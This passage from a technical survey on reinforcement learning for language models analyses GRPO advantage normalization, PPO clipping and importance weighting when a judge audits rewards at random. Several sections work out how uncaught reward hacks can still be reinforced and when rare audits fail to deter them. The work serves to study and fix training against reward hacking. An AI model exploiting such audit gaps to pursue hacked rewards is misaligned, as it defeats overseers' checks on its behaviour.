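| True reward | Capped, full audit | Capped, 10% audit | Exponential, full audit | Exponential, 10% audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
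| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.28 | 2.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 15.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.72 | 2,204 |

The maximum of several noisy estimates is also a convex function of them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that an algorithm that uses this maximum overestimates the value of its best action, because it selects estimates with positive errors more often than ones with negative errors.

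Because the signs are opposite, a cap favors strategies that reliably produce something acceptable, whereas the exponential favors gambles. For example, suppose one strategy always earns 0.5 and another earns 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. The first has the higher mean reward and, under a full audit, also the higher mean exponential weight, at 1.65 against 1.17. With a 10% audit, the mean weights are 15.7 for the first and 221 for the second, so the update favors the gamble.

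Subtracting a baseline does not solve the problem, because it divides every weight on a prompt by the same number and leaves their ratios unchanged. Baselines can correct for luck that is known in advance. *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting* (2023) notes that weighting by total reward can favor attempts that began in a lucky state, and it subtracts the expected reward for that state. The luck of an audit comes after the output, so a baseline cannot correct for it.

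Peng and colleagues found that even ordinary weights occasionally became large enough to make gradients explode, so they capped the weights. *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (2026), a method for control tasks with several competing objectives, also caps its weights, as do He and colleagues. With audited rewards, capping the weights replaces one bias with the other. In the example above, if the largest allowed weight is 20, every output worth more than 0.3 has a mean weight of 2.9, so the update treats an output worth 0.5 the same as one worth 1.

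Taking the exponential before dividing by p works better. An audited output then has weight 1 + (exp(r/β) − 1)/p, and an unaudited one has weight 1. The mean weight is exactly exp(r/β), and the largest weight for an output with reward 1 is 18.2 instead of 22,026.

### The clipped surrogate objective

Clipping has another meaning in proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm from which GRPO takes its objective. A trainer often takes several gradient steps on the same batch, during which the policy drifts away from the one that wrote the outputs. Let ρ be the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, maximize the average of

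min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where the clip function keeps ρ within ε of 1 and ε is typically 0.2. This limits the incentive to move far from the old policy. On seven simulated robotics tasks, the clipped objective reached an average normalized score of 0.82, against −0.39 with no clipping or other restraint.

At the first step, ρ = 1 and clipping has no effect. The gradient is the advantage A times the score. Because the gradient is linear in A, the guarantee still holds for audited rewards with centered advantages.

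Later steps treat positive and negative advantages differently. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) derives the exact gradient, which is ρA times the score, except that it is zero when the advantage is positive and ρ is above 1 + ε, or when the advantage is negative and ρ is below 1 − ε. Opposite advantages therefore stop cancelling. *One Act, Many Masks* (2026) gives an example in which two outputs have advantages of +1 and −1 and the same ratio, 1 + δ, with δ larger than ε. Their average contribution to the objective should be zero, but it is (ε − δ)/2, which is negative.

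Clipping the ratio ρ affects audited rewards much like a kink at zero. Suppose a hack has a 1% chance of being caught by an audit, with an advantage of −99 if caught and 1 otherwise, so that its average advantage is 0. If ρ has reached 1.3, clipping removes the gradient from the positive advantage but not the negative one, and the average multiplier on the score is −1.29. At ρ = 0.7, it is +0.69. If the ratio did not depend on the audit, this bias would pull the policy back toward its earlier version. But a caught hack's large penalty can push its own ratio below 1 − ε in a single step, after which the penalty no longer contributes to the gradient, while hacks that escaped the audit can still be reinforced in later steps. Clipping can then weaken rare, large penalties much as a cap would. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related dispute over whether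 clipping explains why models sometimes improve when trained on random rewards.

*All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) notes that clipping by sign assumes that the signs of the advantages are reliable. They are often unreliable when audits are rare. For example, if the audit rate is 1% and the judge audits one answer in a group of eight right answers, the centered rewards are 87.5 for the audited answer and −12.5 for each of the others, although all eight true advantages are zero. The objective also places no limit on the update for a negative advantage when ρ is above 1. If other updates in the batch make one of the seven unaudited answers more likely, the update that lowers its probability grows in proportion to ρ.

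## Exact results for rewards normalized within a group

The functions in the previous section act on one reward at a time. Standard-deviation normalization acts on a whole group, so an output's advantage also depends on which of its neighbors the judge audits. GRPO computes the advantage of output i as

Aᵢ = (r̂ᵢ − m)/(σ + ε),

where m is the mean of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation. The constant ε, often 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁶, prevents division by zero when all rewards in a group are equal. It rarely matters otherwise, so the calculations below leave it out and give every output in a uniform group an advantage of zero.

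Some implementations use the population standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by G, and others use the sample standard deviation, which divides it by G − 1. Switching from the population to the sample version multiplies every advantage by √((G − 1)/G), about 0.94 in a group of eight, so no advantage changes sign. The calculations use the population version unless otherwise noted.

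Normalization gives every group the same scale. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, note that the squared advantages in a group always average 1, so a prompt with rewards in the hundreds cannot outweigh a prompt with rewards between 0 and 1. But a reward far from the mean increases the standard deviation it is divided by. This effect is extreme for audited rewards, because a single audited output can account for almost all of its group's spread.

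### Groups of two

Nomand, Voss and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, show that a centered update is an average over all pairs of outputs in the group. Apart from the constant factor (G − 1)/G, each pair contributes

½(r̂ᵢ − r̂ⱼ)(sᵢ − sⱼ).

The rewards enter only through their difference, which is linear, so the noise from random audits averages out.

In a group of two, normalization replaces this difference with its sign. Each reward lies one standard deviation from their mean, so the higher reward gets an advantage of +1 and the lower one gets −1, however far apart they are. If the rewards are equal, both get 0.

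Suppose one output has a known value of 0.5, while the other is worth 0.9 but the judge audits it only 10% of the time. The better output's audited reward is 9 with probability 0.1 and 0 with probability 0.9. Its expected advantage is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the average update makes it less likely. With centering alone, its expected advantage would be (0.9 − 0.5)/2 = +0.2. Even if the better output were worth 9,000, its expected normalized advantage would still be −0.8. The expected normalized advantage has the correct sign only if the audit rate is above ½.

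If the judge audits both outputs independently at the same rate p, and both are worth more than zero, there are four cases:

- The judge audits both, with probability p², and the better output gets +1.
- It audits only the better one, with probability p(1 − p), and the better output gets +1.
- It audits only the worse one, with the same probability p(1 − p), and the better output gets −1.
- It audits neither, and both get 0.

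The two middle cases cancel, so the first output's expected advantage is p² times the sign of the true difference. The direction is right, but the size no longer reflects how much better one output is. At a 1% audit rate, an output worth 1 has the same expected advantage, 0.0001, over an output worth 0.99 as over one worth 0.01. Its expected advantage over an output worth exactly 0 is 0.01, a hundred times as large, because auditing an output worth 0 cannot raise its estimated reward above the other's.

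The expected advantage also depends on whether the judge audits the outputs together. If it audits both with probability p and otherwise audits neither, the expected advantage is p instead of p². Centered advantages have the same expected value under both schemes.

With different audit rates p₁ and p₂, the same count of cases gives the first output an expected advantage of

p₁ − p₂ + p₁p₂ · sign(r₁/p₁ − r₂/p₂).

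The difference between the audit rates usually outweighs the comparison of rewards. If two outputs are equally good and the judge audits the first 50% of the time and the second 5% of the time, the first has an expected advantage of +0.425. The advantage is the same even if the second output is a hundred times as valuable.

### One audited reward in a larger group

At low audit rates, most groups contain no audited output with a nonzero reward, and most of the rest contain just one. Suppose a group has one reward of R > 0 and G − 1 rewards of 0. The mean is R/G, so the nonzero reward lies R(G − 1)/G above it. Dividing by the standard deviation, R√(G − 1)/G, gives that output an advantage of √(G − 1) and each of the others an advantage of −1/√(G − 1).

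R cancels, so in a group of eight the audited output gets a normalized advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38, whether R is 1 or 100. The factor 1/p was supposed to make up for the outputs that the judge does not see. But if the audit rate is uniform and unaudited outputs receive 0, dividing by p multiplies every reward in the group by the same number, which has no effect on the normalized advantages.

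No reward can get an advantage larger than √(G − 1) in absolute value. Li and colleagues prove this with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Let eⱼ be the deviations from the group mean. They sum to zero and their squares sum to Gσ², so

eᵢ² = (the sum of the other deviations)² ≤ (G − 1)(Gσ² − eᵢ²),

which rearranges to |eᵢ| ≤ σ√(G − 1). According to *REINFORCE++*, advantages explode when a group's rewards are nearly equal, because the divisor approaches zero. The bound rules out an explosion in the advantages themselves. What does happen is that a difference of 0.001 between two rewards can have as much influence as a difference of 1.

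For pass/fail rewards at a uniform audit rate, the damage is limited to length. If n of the G outputs have nonzero rewards, the average of advantage times score over the group is

σ₀ × (mean score of those n outputs − mean score of the rest),

where σ₀ = √(n(G − n))/G is the standard deviation of the same group with its nonzero rewards set to 1. Under a full audit, the difference between the mean scores has expected value ∇μ/(μ(1 − μ)), so the expected update is

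E[σ₀]/(μ(1 − μ)) · ∇μ.

With random audits, an output has a nonzero reward with probability pμ instead of μ, and the expected update becomes E[σ₀]/(μ(1 − pμ)) · ∇μ. The expected updates under full and random audits both point in the direction of ∇μ. For a group of eight and a success rate of ½, the full audit gives 1.86∇μ and the 1% audit gives 0.026∇μ, about a seventieth as much. Centering alone gives 0.875∇μ in both cases. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) also writes the update in terms of the group's standard deviation and relates it to the limit of very large groups, where the update follows the gradient of a different function of the success rate.

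*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* shows that normalization also does not remove the bias from dropping uniform groups. For example, a correct answer in a mixed pair always gets an advantage of 1. Normalizing with the prompt's exact mean and standard deviation would instead give it √((1 − μ)/μ), which is 1.73 when the success rate μ is 25%.

### Frequent small gains against rare large losses

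Normalization can reverse an update even when the trainer receives every reward. *Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates* (Gupta, 2026) studies agents that call a tool with a random result. To save computation, a cache can run the tool once and give the same result to every agent in the group that makes the same call. The cache leaves the distribution of each agent's reward unchanged but makes the rewards within a group depend on one another.

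In the model, each agent in a group of G chooses between two actions. Action A always pays v, and action B pays a random amount Y. If N agents choose B and share one result, the group contains only two different rewards. The average of centered reward times score is then

N(G − N)/G² · (Y − v),

and the standard deviation is √(N(G − N))/G · |Y − v|. Dividing leaves √(N(G − N))/G times the sign of Y − v. Since the agents choose before the tool runs, N and Y are independent, and the expected update toward B is

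S · [P(Y > v) − P(Y < v)],

where S is the mean of √(N(G − N))/G. The update follows B's chance of winning minus its chance of losing, while the policy gradient follows the difference between Y's mean and v. An action that usually wins by a little and occasionally loses by a lot can have a positive expected update and a negative true gradient.

If B pays 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, the bracket equals 2q − 1 for any v between 0 and 1. The normalized update with a shared result favors B whenever q is above ½, whereas B is the better action only if q is above v. For a constant reward of 0.9 against a payment of 1 with probability 0.8, and a policy that picks each action half the time, the true gradient toward B is −0.025. Gupta computed the expected updates exactly by summing over all possible groups:

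| Group size | Normalized, independent results | Normalized, shared result | Centered only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.150 | +0.150 | −0.013 |
| 4 | +0.187 | +0.242 | −0.019 |
| 8 | +0.112 | +0.278 | −0.022 |
| 16 | +0.006 | +0.290 | −0.023 |
| 32 | −0.060 | +0.295 | −0.024 |
| 64 | −0.079 | +0.298 | −0.025 |

Centering alone always gives the right sign, and its value approaches the true gradient as G grows and the factor (G − 1)/G approaches 1. Normalization with independent results gives the wrong sign for group sizes up to 16. Sharing results between agents makes no difference in a group of two, because a pair that contains both actions has only one result from B.

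A group of eight in which four agents choose B shows why the sign is wrong. With probability 0.41, all four succeed and earn 1, while the others earn 0.9, so centering gives each B agent an advantage of +0.05. It is equally likely that exactly one of the four fails, in which case the B agents' average centered advantage is −0.075. The loss is therefore larger than the gain before division. But the standard deviation is 0.05 in the first case and 0.32 in the second, so after division the B agents average +1 when all of them succeed and only −0.24 when one fails. Because the divisor is smallest when all the B agents succeed, division magnifies their small gains more than their losses.

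Larger groups fix this problem only if the results are independent. If the agents share one result, adding more agents provides no more information about the tool. As the group grows, the expected update approaches +0.3, and its variance within one group approaches 0.16 (a standard deviation of 0.4).

Gupta repeated the calculation for 540 combinations of group size, policy and payoffs. The normalized update had the wrong sign in 54 of them (10%) with independent results and in 108 (20%) with shared ones, while the centered update never did. Replacing ε = 0 with 10⁻⁴ did not change these counts. Gupta chose these combinations to bring out the effect, so the percentages are not estimates of how often normalization reverses an update in practice. The study did not train a language model.

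Random audits produce the same kind of gamble. In the earlier pair, one output has a known value of 0.5, and the other is worth 0.9 but is audited by the judge only 10% of the time. The second output scores higher only when it is audited. If the policy chooses each output half the time, the true gradient toward the second is +0.10. In groups of eight with independent audits, the expected normalized update toward it is −0.26. If a single draw decides the audit for every copy of that output in the group, Gupta's formula applies directly and gives −0.37.

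Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that shared outcomes affect models that predict probabilities. A model states the chance that an experiment succeeds, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the result that occurred. All predictions in a group are scored against the same recorded result. Centering gives (G − 1)/G times the true advantage, as usual, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating the probability it believes.

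Normalizing rewards within a group can favor an overconfident prediction over an accurate one. Suppose the true chance of success is 70% and a group contains two predictions, 70% and 80%. The 70% prediction has the higher expected reward, −0.611 against −0.639. But the 80% prediction scores higher whenever the experiment succeeds, and normalization gives the higher-scoring prediction in a pair an advantage of +1 and the other −1. The expected normalized advantage of the 80% prediction is therefore 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. In any pair, the prediction that gives the likelier outcome a higher probability has a positive expected advantage, however overconfident it is.

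For larger groups, Bereket and Leskovec derive an approximation. If the true chance is P, the expected advantage of a prediction x is about

P · (r(x, 1) − m₁)/σ₁ + (1 − P) · (r(x, 0) − m₀)/σ₀,

where r(x, 1) is its reward after a success, m₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards after a success, and the subscript 0 marks the same quantities after a failure. When the predictions cluster above ½, rewards vary more after a failure. σ₀ is then larger than σ₁, so the penalty for overconfidence counts for less, and the policy becomes still more overconfident.

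Bereket and Leskovec expect other scoring rules that reward honest probabilities to cause overconfidence too. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training models to forecast events, gives a more general condition. Normalization leaves the honest prediction optimal only if the rewards have the same standard deviation under every possible outcome. Otherwise the target shifts with the policy. Depending on the standard deviations, it can become sharper or flatter, or move probability from one outcome to another.

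### Audits that catch hacks

Audits correct the proxy reward by large negative amounts, so normalization limits the penalty. By Li and colleagues' lemma, a larger correction can make up for a lower audit rate if advantages are only centered. If they are normalized, the size of the correction hardly matters once it is large. Li and colleagues call this saturation, and prove that if one output's reward falls toward −∞ while the others in its group stay within a fixed range, its normalized advantage approaches −√(G − 1) and every other output's approaches +1/√(G − 1). The second limit is as harmful as the first, because a hack that escaped the audit gets almost the same positive advantage as a correct answer in the same group.

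Their worked example is a group of four hacks and four failures in the arithmetic environment, where the audit rate is 28% and a caught hack receives a reward of −5.94. If the judge catches one hack, its normalized advantage is −2.42, while the three other hacks get +0.59 each and the failures +0.17 each. These figures use the sample standard deviation, for which the limits in a group of eight are −2.47 and +0.35, so the caught hack's penalty is already close to the largest possible.

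To measure the overall effect, Li and colleagues add up the hacks' advantages and divide by the group size. A positive value of this push reinforces hacking. The table gives the push for each possible number of catches:

| Hacks caught | Probability | Push, centered | Push, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.9% | +0.25 | +0.47 |
| 1 | 41.8% | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| 2 | 24.4% | −0.64 | −0.21 |
| 3 | 6.3% | −1.09 | −0.33 |
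| 4 | 0.6% | −1.54 | −0.47 |
| Average | | −0.25 | +0.016 |

In the centered column, each additional catch lowers the push by the same amount, 0.45, and the average is −0.25, exactly as in a full audit with centered advantages. In the normalized column, the first catch lowers the push by 0.55 and each later one by only about 0.13, so the rare groups with several catches no longer offset the groups with none. With normalization, a full audit gives −0.468 and no audit gives +0.468, so audits that should match the full audit on average slightly reinforce hacks instead.

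Using the weights is still better than not using them here. Without them, if the judge checks the whole group 28% of the time and each caught hack receives the target reward of −0.8, the average push is 0.72 × 0.468 − 0.28 × 0.468 = +0.206.

At lower audit rates, the corrections stop working. If a group has h hacks, the judge misses all of them with probability (1 − p)ʰ, and the push is then the same as without an audit. In the remaining groups, normalized advantages are bounded, so the push can change only by a limited amount. Li and colleagues conclude that the expected push approaches its unaudited value as p approaches zero, whatever reward a caught hack receives. In the example, at a 1% audit rate, the judge catches at least one hack in only 3.9% of groups. Even if every such group had the most negative push possible, the average push would be +0.43. With centered advantages, the average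 push would remain −0.25.

Normalization does not always prevent the weights from working. In Li and colleagues' counterexample, a group consists of one hack and one failure. The hack's advantage is positive if it escapes and equally large but negative if the judge catches it, so its average is proportional to 1 − 2p, which is negative, as it should be, when p exceeds ½. This is the same as the pair calculation, with the hack winning whenever the judge does not check.

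Because the push is no longer linear in the number of catches, it also depends on how the trainer groups its audits. Li and colleagues compare auditing a whole group with probability p against auditing each passing output separately at the same rate. Separate audits lower the push more if the push for partly caught groups lies, on average, below the straight line between its values at no catches and at a full catch.

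Which auditing scheme discourages hacking more depends on the penalty for caught hacks. In a group of sixteen with eight hacks, two correct answers and six failures, suppose a pass earns 3.5, a failure earns 0.5, and the judge audits 40% of the passing outputs. If caught hacks receive 0, the push toward hacking is 0.116 with whole-group audits and 0.132 with separate audits. If they receive −11.5, it is 0.033 with whole-group audits and −0.149 with separate audits. Under separate audits, a heavy penalty for one hack increases the group's standard deviation so much that uncaught hacks in the same group lose most of their advantage.

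Losing the scale can also be convenient. If a group's passing outputs are all hacks and the judge catches every one, giving them any reward below that of a failure produces the same normalized advantages. A trainer who audits whole groups of this kind therefore doesn't have to tune the size of the penalty.

### Correcting advantages after normalization

A trainer who wants normalized advantages can keep them unbiased under random audits by weighting the advantages instead of the rewards. An earlier section gave the formula

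Â = A(weak) + (Z/q)(A(full) − A(weak)),

where A(weak) and A(full) are now an output's normalized advantages before and after an audit of the whole group, and Z is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues credit the idea to Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman, who proposed it for coding agents.

The proof takes one line. Once the group exists, A(weak) and A(full) are fixed numbers, and Z/q has mean 1, so

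E[Â] = A(weak) + A(full) − A(weak) = A(full).

Since Z/q has variance (1 − q)/q, the variance of the corrected advantage is

Var(Â) = (1 − q)/q · (A(full) − A(weak))².

The noise is large only in groups where the audit would change the advantages a lot. If the initial check made no mistakes in a group, the correction is zero and adds no noise.

In the group of four hacks and four failures, a hack's advantage is +0.94 with the unaudited rewards and −0.94 after a full audit. With q = 0.28, its corrected advantage is −5.75 if the judge audits the group and +0.94 if not. The average is −0.94, the same as after a full audit, and the variance is 9. The average push is −0.468, compared with +0.016 for weighted rewards at the same expected number of calls to the judge.

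The corrected advantage of −5.75 is far beyond the limit for a normalized advantage in a group of eight, as the correction requires. If the training code normalizes the corrected advantages again, −5.75 shrinks to −0.94 and the average push returns to +0.206, the same as for unweighted whole-group audits. Li and colleagues therefore switched off the trainer's normalization. Centering the corrected advantages again is harmless because they already sum to zero within each group.

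The correction reproduces the fully audited normalized update, but that update can itself point the wrong way, as it does in Gupta's table for groups of up to 16. Trainers who want the policy gradient need centered advantages, with or without audits. The noise that remains after an unbiased correction also affects the outcome of training.

### Why the standard deviation is not part of the baseline

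Subtracting a baseline that is independent of the output adds no bias. Xie and colleagues apply this to a method that scores each reasoning step separately, and they describe the group means and standard deviations as components of the baseline. They argue that the estimator would be unbiased if these statistics came only from the other outputs in the group, because they would then be independent of the output being scored. Including that output, they argue, adds a bias that shrinks as 1/G.

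The argument is correct for the mean, because the subtracted term averages to zero. A divisor does not drop out in this way, because it also multiplies the reward. One can write a normalized advantage as a reward minus something,

(r̂ᵢ − m)/σ = r̂ᵢ − [r̂ᵢ − (r̂ᵢ − m)/σ],

but the bracket contains the output's own reward, so it is not a valid baseline.

Computing the mean and standard deviation from the other outputs removes the dependence, so the expected update is E[1/σ] · ∇μ, as with the separately computed divisor in an earlier section. The update still weights prompts differently, because E[1/σ] depends on how much a prompt's rewards vary.

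Dividing by the standard deviation of only the other outputs' rewards is also unusable when audits are rare. Consider a group of eight right answers at a 1% audit rate. If the judge audits one of them, there is a 93% chance that it audits none of the other seven, and the standard deviation of their rewards is then exactly zero. The training code would divide the audited reward of 100 by ε alone, which gives an advantage of a million if ε is 10⁻⁴. Including the output's own reward in the divisor prevents this but also causes saturation.

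The claim that the bias shrinks as 1/G also needs qualification. Larger groups make the divisor less dependent on any one reward, but the expected update approaches the gradient divided by the prompt's standard deviation, so prompts are still weighted differently. A 1/G rate also doesn't guarantee the right sign at practical group sizes, as the groups of 8 and 16 in Gupta's table show. If the outputs in a group share a random outcome, larger groups do not remove the bias at all.

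Xie and colleagues normalize step scores for a practical reason. When they removed the normalization, the model learned to put its entire solution into a single step, which received all the credit. They attribute this to criteria that every output satisfied, which still produced large positive advantages. Subtracting the mean would remove those advantages without any division.

The group version of *REINFORCE++* subtracts the group's mean, then divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group's. The batch might contain 1,024 outputs, so a single ordinary reward hardly affects this divisor. All prompts in the batch share it, so dividing by it doesn't change their relative weights. This works less well with audits, because the divisor then depends mainly on the audited outputs. At a 1% audit rate and a 50% success rate, a batch of 1,024 contains about five nonzero rewards,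 and its standard deviation varies by about a quarter from one batch to the next.

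## Which objective a normalized update follows in large groups

As the number of independent outputs per prompt grows, the group's mean and standard deviation settle at fixed values: the prompt's mean reward μ and the standard deviation of a single output's reward, written σ∞ here. Dividing by a fixed number is a linear operation, so in a very large group the expected update on the prompt is

∇μ/σ∞.

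This has the direction of the true gradient. But σ∞ differs between prompts, so prompts whose rewards vary little get more weight than others.

*SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models for long conversations, proves that once G is large enough, the expected update differs from this limit by at most a constant divided by G. The theorem assumes that the outputs in a group are independent, that σ∞ is above zero, that all conversations have the same number of turns, and that very large rewards are rare enough for the averages in the proof to exist.

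For single-turn outputs, the proof splits the update into (T₁ − T₂)/σ. T₁ is the average of reward times score, with expected value ∇μ, and T₂ is the group's mean reward times its mean score, with expected value ∇μ/G. Near the limit,

1/σ ≈ 1/σ∞ − (σ − σ∞)/σ∞².

T₁ and σ come from the same outputs, so their random errors are correlated. Each error is typically of order 1/√G, so the average of their product is of order 1/G.

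The paper notes that changing the learning rate can absorb the factor 1/σ∞. This is true for one prompt, but no single learning rate can undo a factor that differs between prompts.

### Fully checked pass/fail rewards

If the judge checks every output and rewards are 0 or 1, then σ∞ = √(μ(1 − μ)). By the chain rule, the gradient of a function h(μ) is h′(μ)∇μ, so the update follows the function whose derivative is 1/√(μ(1 − μ)). That function is 2 arcsin √μ:

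d/dμ (2 arcsin √μ) = 2 · 1/√(1 − μ) · 1/(2√μ) = 1/√(μ(1 − μ)).

A normalized update therefore increases the average of 2 arcsin √μ over prompts, while a centered update increases the average of μ. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* obtains this objective as the limit of its exact formula for a finite group. Two papers had already derived it in October 2025: Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, and Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*

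The weight 1/√(μ(1 − μ)) is 2 for a prompt that the policy solves half the time, 4.6 at a success rate of 5% or 95%, and 10 at 1% or 99%. Raising a success rate from 1% to 2% counts about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%.

Small groups weaken this effect. The standard deviation of a finite group is on average below σ∞, and the second-order formula for the Jensen gap gives the expected update as a fraction of its limit:

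1 − 1/(8Gμ(1 − μ)).

According to exact sums in the same paper, a prompt with a 50% success rate needs a group of 11 outputs for its weight to reach 95% of its large-group limit, and a prompt with a 5% success rate needs 69. In groups of eight, the 5% prompt's weight reaches only 54% of its limit. That is 1.33 times the weight of the 50% prompt, compared with 2.3 times in very large groups.

The paper also applies the formulas to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 math problems with measured success rates for the model Llama-3.1-8B. It treats each problem as a separate one-parameter policy. In the large-group limit, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% account for 24.7% of the total update with normalization and 13.9% with centering alone. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 17.0% and 14.3%.

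### Randomly audited rewards

These papers assume that the judge checks every output. The extension to random audits below is not from them, but it takes only one more step. An audited pass/fail reward is 1/p with probability pμ and 0 otherwise. Its mean is μ and its mean square is μ/p, so

σ∞² = μ/p − μ² = μ(1 − pμ)/p.

The expected update in a very large group is then

√(p/(μ(1 − pμ))) · ∇μ = ∇(2 arcsin √(pμ)).

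Normalization cancels the factor 1/p, so a randomly audited group is equivalent in training to a fully checked group with success rate pμ. The objective is therefore the arcsine objective with pμ in place of μ, or 2 arcsin √(pμ). When p is small, this is close to 2√(pμ), because arcsin x is close to x for small x.

The table gives the weight on ∇μ in very large groups, relative to a prompt with a 50% success rate:

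| Success rate | Centered | Normalized, full audit | Normalized, 50% audit | Normalized, 1% audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 5.0 | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| 5% | 1 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 95% | 1 | 2.3 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| 99% | 1 | 5.0 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

Random audits keep the extra weight on nearly unsolved prompts but remove it from nearly solved ones. When every output is audited, almost all outputs for a nearly solved prompt get the same reward, so the standard deviation is small and the update is large. With random audits, a right answer gets 1/p if the judge checks it and 0 if not, so the rewards vary widely even if every answer is right. At any audit rate up to 50%, a prompt's weight falls steadily as its success rate rises.

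This matters if the remaining failures are serious. When a model gets a task right 99% of the time, normalization with a full audit makes training on the remaining 1% of attempts five times as strong as training on a prompt the model gets right 50% of the time. With a 1% audit, training on those failures is weaker than training on the 50% prompt.

Normalization also makes a prompt's weight depend on its audit rate p. When p is small, the expected update is proportional to √p, so a trainer who audits one set of prompts at 4% and another at 1% gives the first set twice the weight. With centered rewards, the expected update does not depend on the audit rate.

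*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) points out that normalization rescales a penalty for moving away from a reference model if the penalty is included in the reward, but not if it is added afterwards. For a prompt with a 50% success rate, going from a full audit to a 1% audit makes the normalized update 14 times shorter in very large groups, so a penalty added afterwards at the same strength counts 14 times as much relative to the reward.

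### A chosen objective or an error?

A normalized update is biased only relative to a target. If the target is the average success rate, its weights are an error, but a trainer may have good reasons to prefer another target. All increasing functions of the success rate have the same maximum, where the policy solves every prompt. Davis and Recht note that for a single prompt, maximizing any of these functions is the same problem. With several prompts, even a plain average depends on which prompts the trainer collected and how often each appears. Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026) show in *Prompts Live on an Arc* that every rule for sampling prompts implicitly defines its own objective.

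For pass/fail rewards, the normalized update is an exactly unbiased estimate of an objective's gradient at any group size. Davis and Recht hold the number of right answers among the other outputs fixed. An output's advantage then has one value if it is right and another if it is wrong, so its expected contribution is ∇μ times the difference between the two values. Averaging over the other outputs gives ∇μ times a function of μ, and integrating that function gives the objective. Replacing μ with pμ extends the argument to uniform random audits.

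The arcsine also has a statistical justification. An observed success rate is noisier near 50% than near 0% or 100%, but transforming it with 2 arcsin √μ makes its variance about 1/G across most of the range. Statisticians have long used this transformation to make proportions comparable. Thrampoulidis and colleagues turn the idea into a design method, in which the user chooses any smooth function F of the success rate and multiplies the centered advantages by F′ at the group's observed success rate. For example, someone who plans to sample K answers and needs only one to be right can choose F(μ) = 1 − (1 − μ)^K, the chance that at least one succeeds.

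With fully checked pass/fail rewards, normalization is a legitimate choice of objective, but Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of the transformed objectives to the plain success rate. *Advantage Shaping* calls the normalized gradient a biased estimate of the success rate's gradient. This is consistent with the normalized gradient being nearly unbiased for the arcsine objective.

With rare audits, however, the objective that a trainer gets can be very different from the one in the large-group formula. If Gp is well below 1, almost every group with a nonzero reward has exactly one. A group contains an audited right answer with probability of about Gpμ. Its update is √(G − 1)/G times the difference between that answer's score and the mean score of the others, which averages about ∇μ/μ. Multiplying these gives

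p√(G − 1) · ∇μ.

The success rate μ has cancelled out of the weight, so all prompts count equally, as they do with centering. The next table shows how slowly the weights approach their limit at a 1% audit rate, using the weight of a prompt with a 5% success rate relative to one with 50%:

| Outputs per group (G) | Expected audits (Gp) | Relative weight of the 5% prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08 | 1.01 |
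| 100 | 1 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.00 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 3.07 |
| Limit | | 3.16 |

A trainer who normalizes to emphasize hard prompts gets almost none of that emphasis in groups of eight. For pass/fail rewards this is harmless, since the update is closer to the true gradient than the theory predicts. That closeness is not guaranteed for partial-credit rewards or for corrections to a proxy reward. When few outputs in a group are audited, the update can even lower a prompt's mean reward, as the earlier calculations for small groups show. In that case, the update is not following an objective that increases with each prompt's mean reward.

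Larger groups also do not help if the outputs share a random outcome, as in Gupta's example of a single tool result for the whole group. The standard deviation then depends on that one result, so it never settles at a constant. By contrast, *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) proves that a centered update keeps its usual expected value when outputs share random events, because scores average to zero whatever those events are.

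Finally, overseers may want to optimize the average reward itself. This makes sense if the reward measures a cost or a harm and the prompts reflect how people use the model. Suppose a change to the policy raises the success rate on one prompt from 50% to 52% and lowers it on another from 1% to 0.5%. The average success rate rises by 0.75 percentage points, but the averages of 2 arcsin √μ and √μ both fall. Normalized training in large groups would therefore push the policy away from this change, with or without audits.

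A trainer can emphasize hard prompts without dividing by the group's standard deviation, by multiplying centered advantages by a weight based on earlier audits of the same prompt. Because this weight is fixed before the new outputs are generated, it cannot change the direction of the expected update on that prompt, whatever the rewards are. It also makes the choice of objective explicit.

### Dropping groups with equal rewards

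Many trainers drop groups whose rewards are all equal. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO* estimates that these make up 44% of fully checked groups of eight on Big-Math.

In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (first version January 2026), Yang, Chen and colleagues study centered advantages in the groups that remain. For independent pass/fail rewards, an output's advantage differs from its exact value, r − μ, by μ minus the group's mean reward. They prove that in these groups this error is negative on average for hard prompts (μ below ½), positive for easy ones and zero at μ = ½.

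The reason is that a hard prompt produces many more groups of only wrong answers than of only right ones. Dropping both kinds raises the average group mean to

(μ − μ^G)/(1 − μ^G − (1 − μ)^G).

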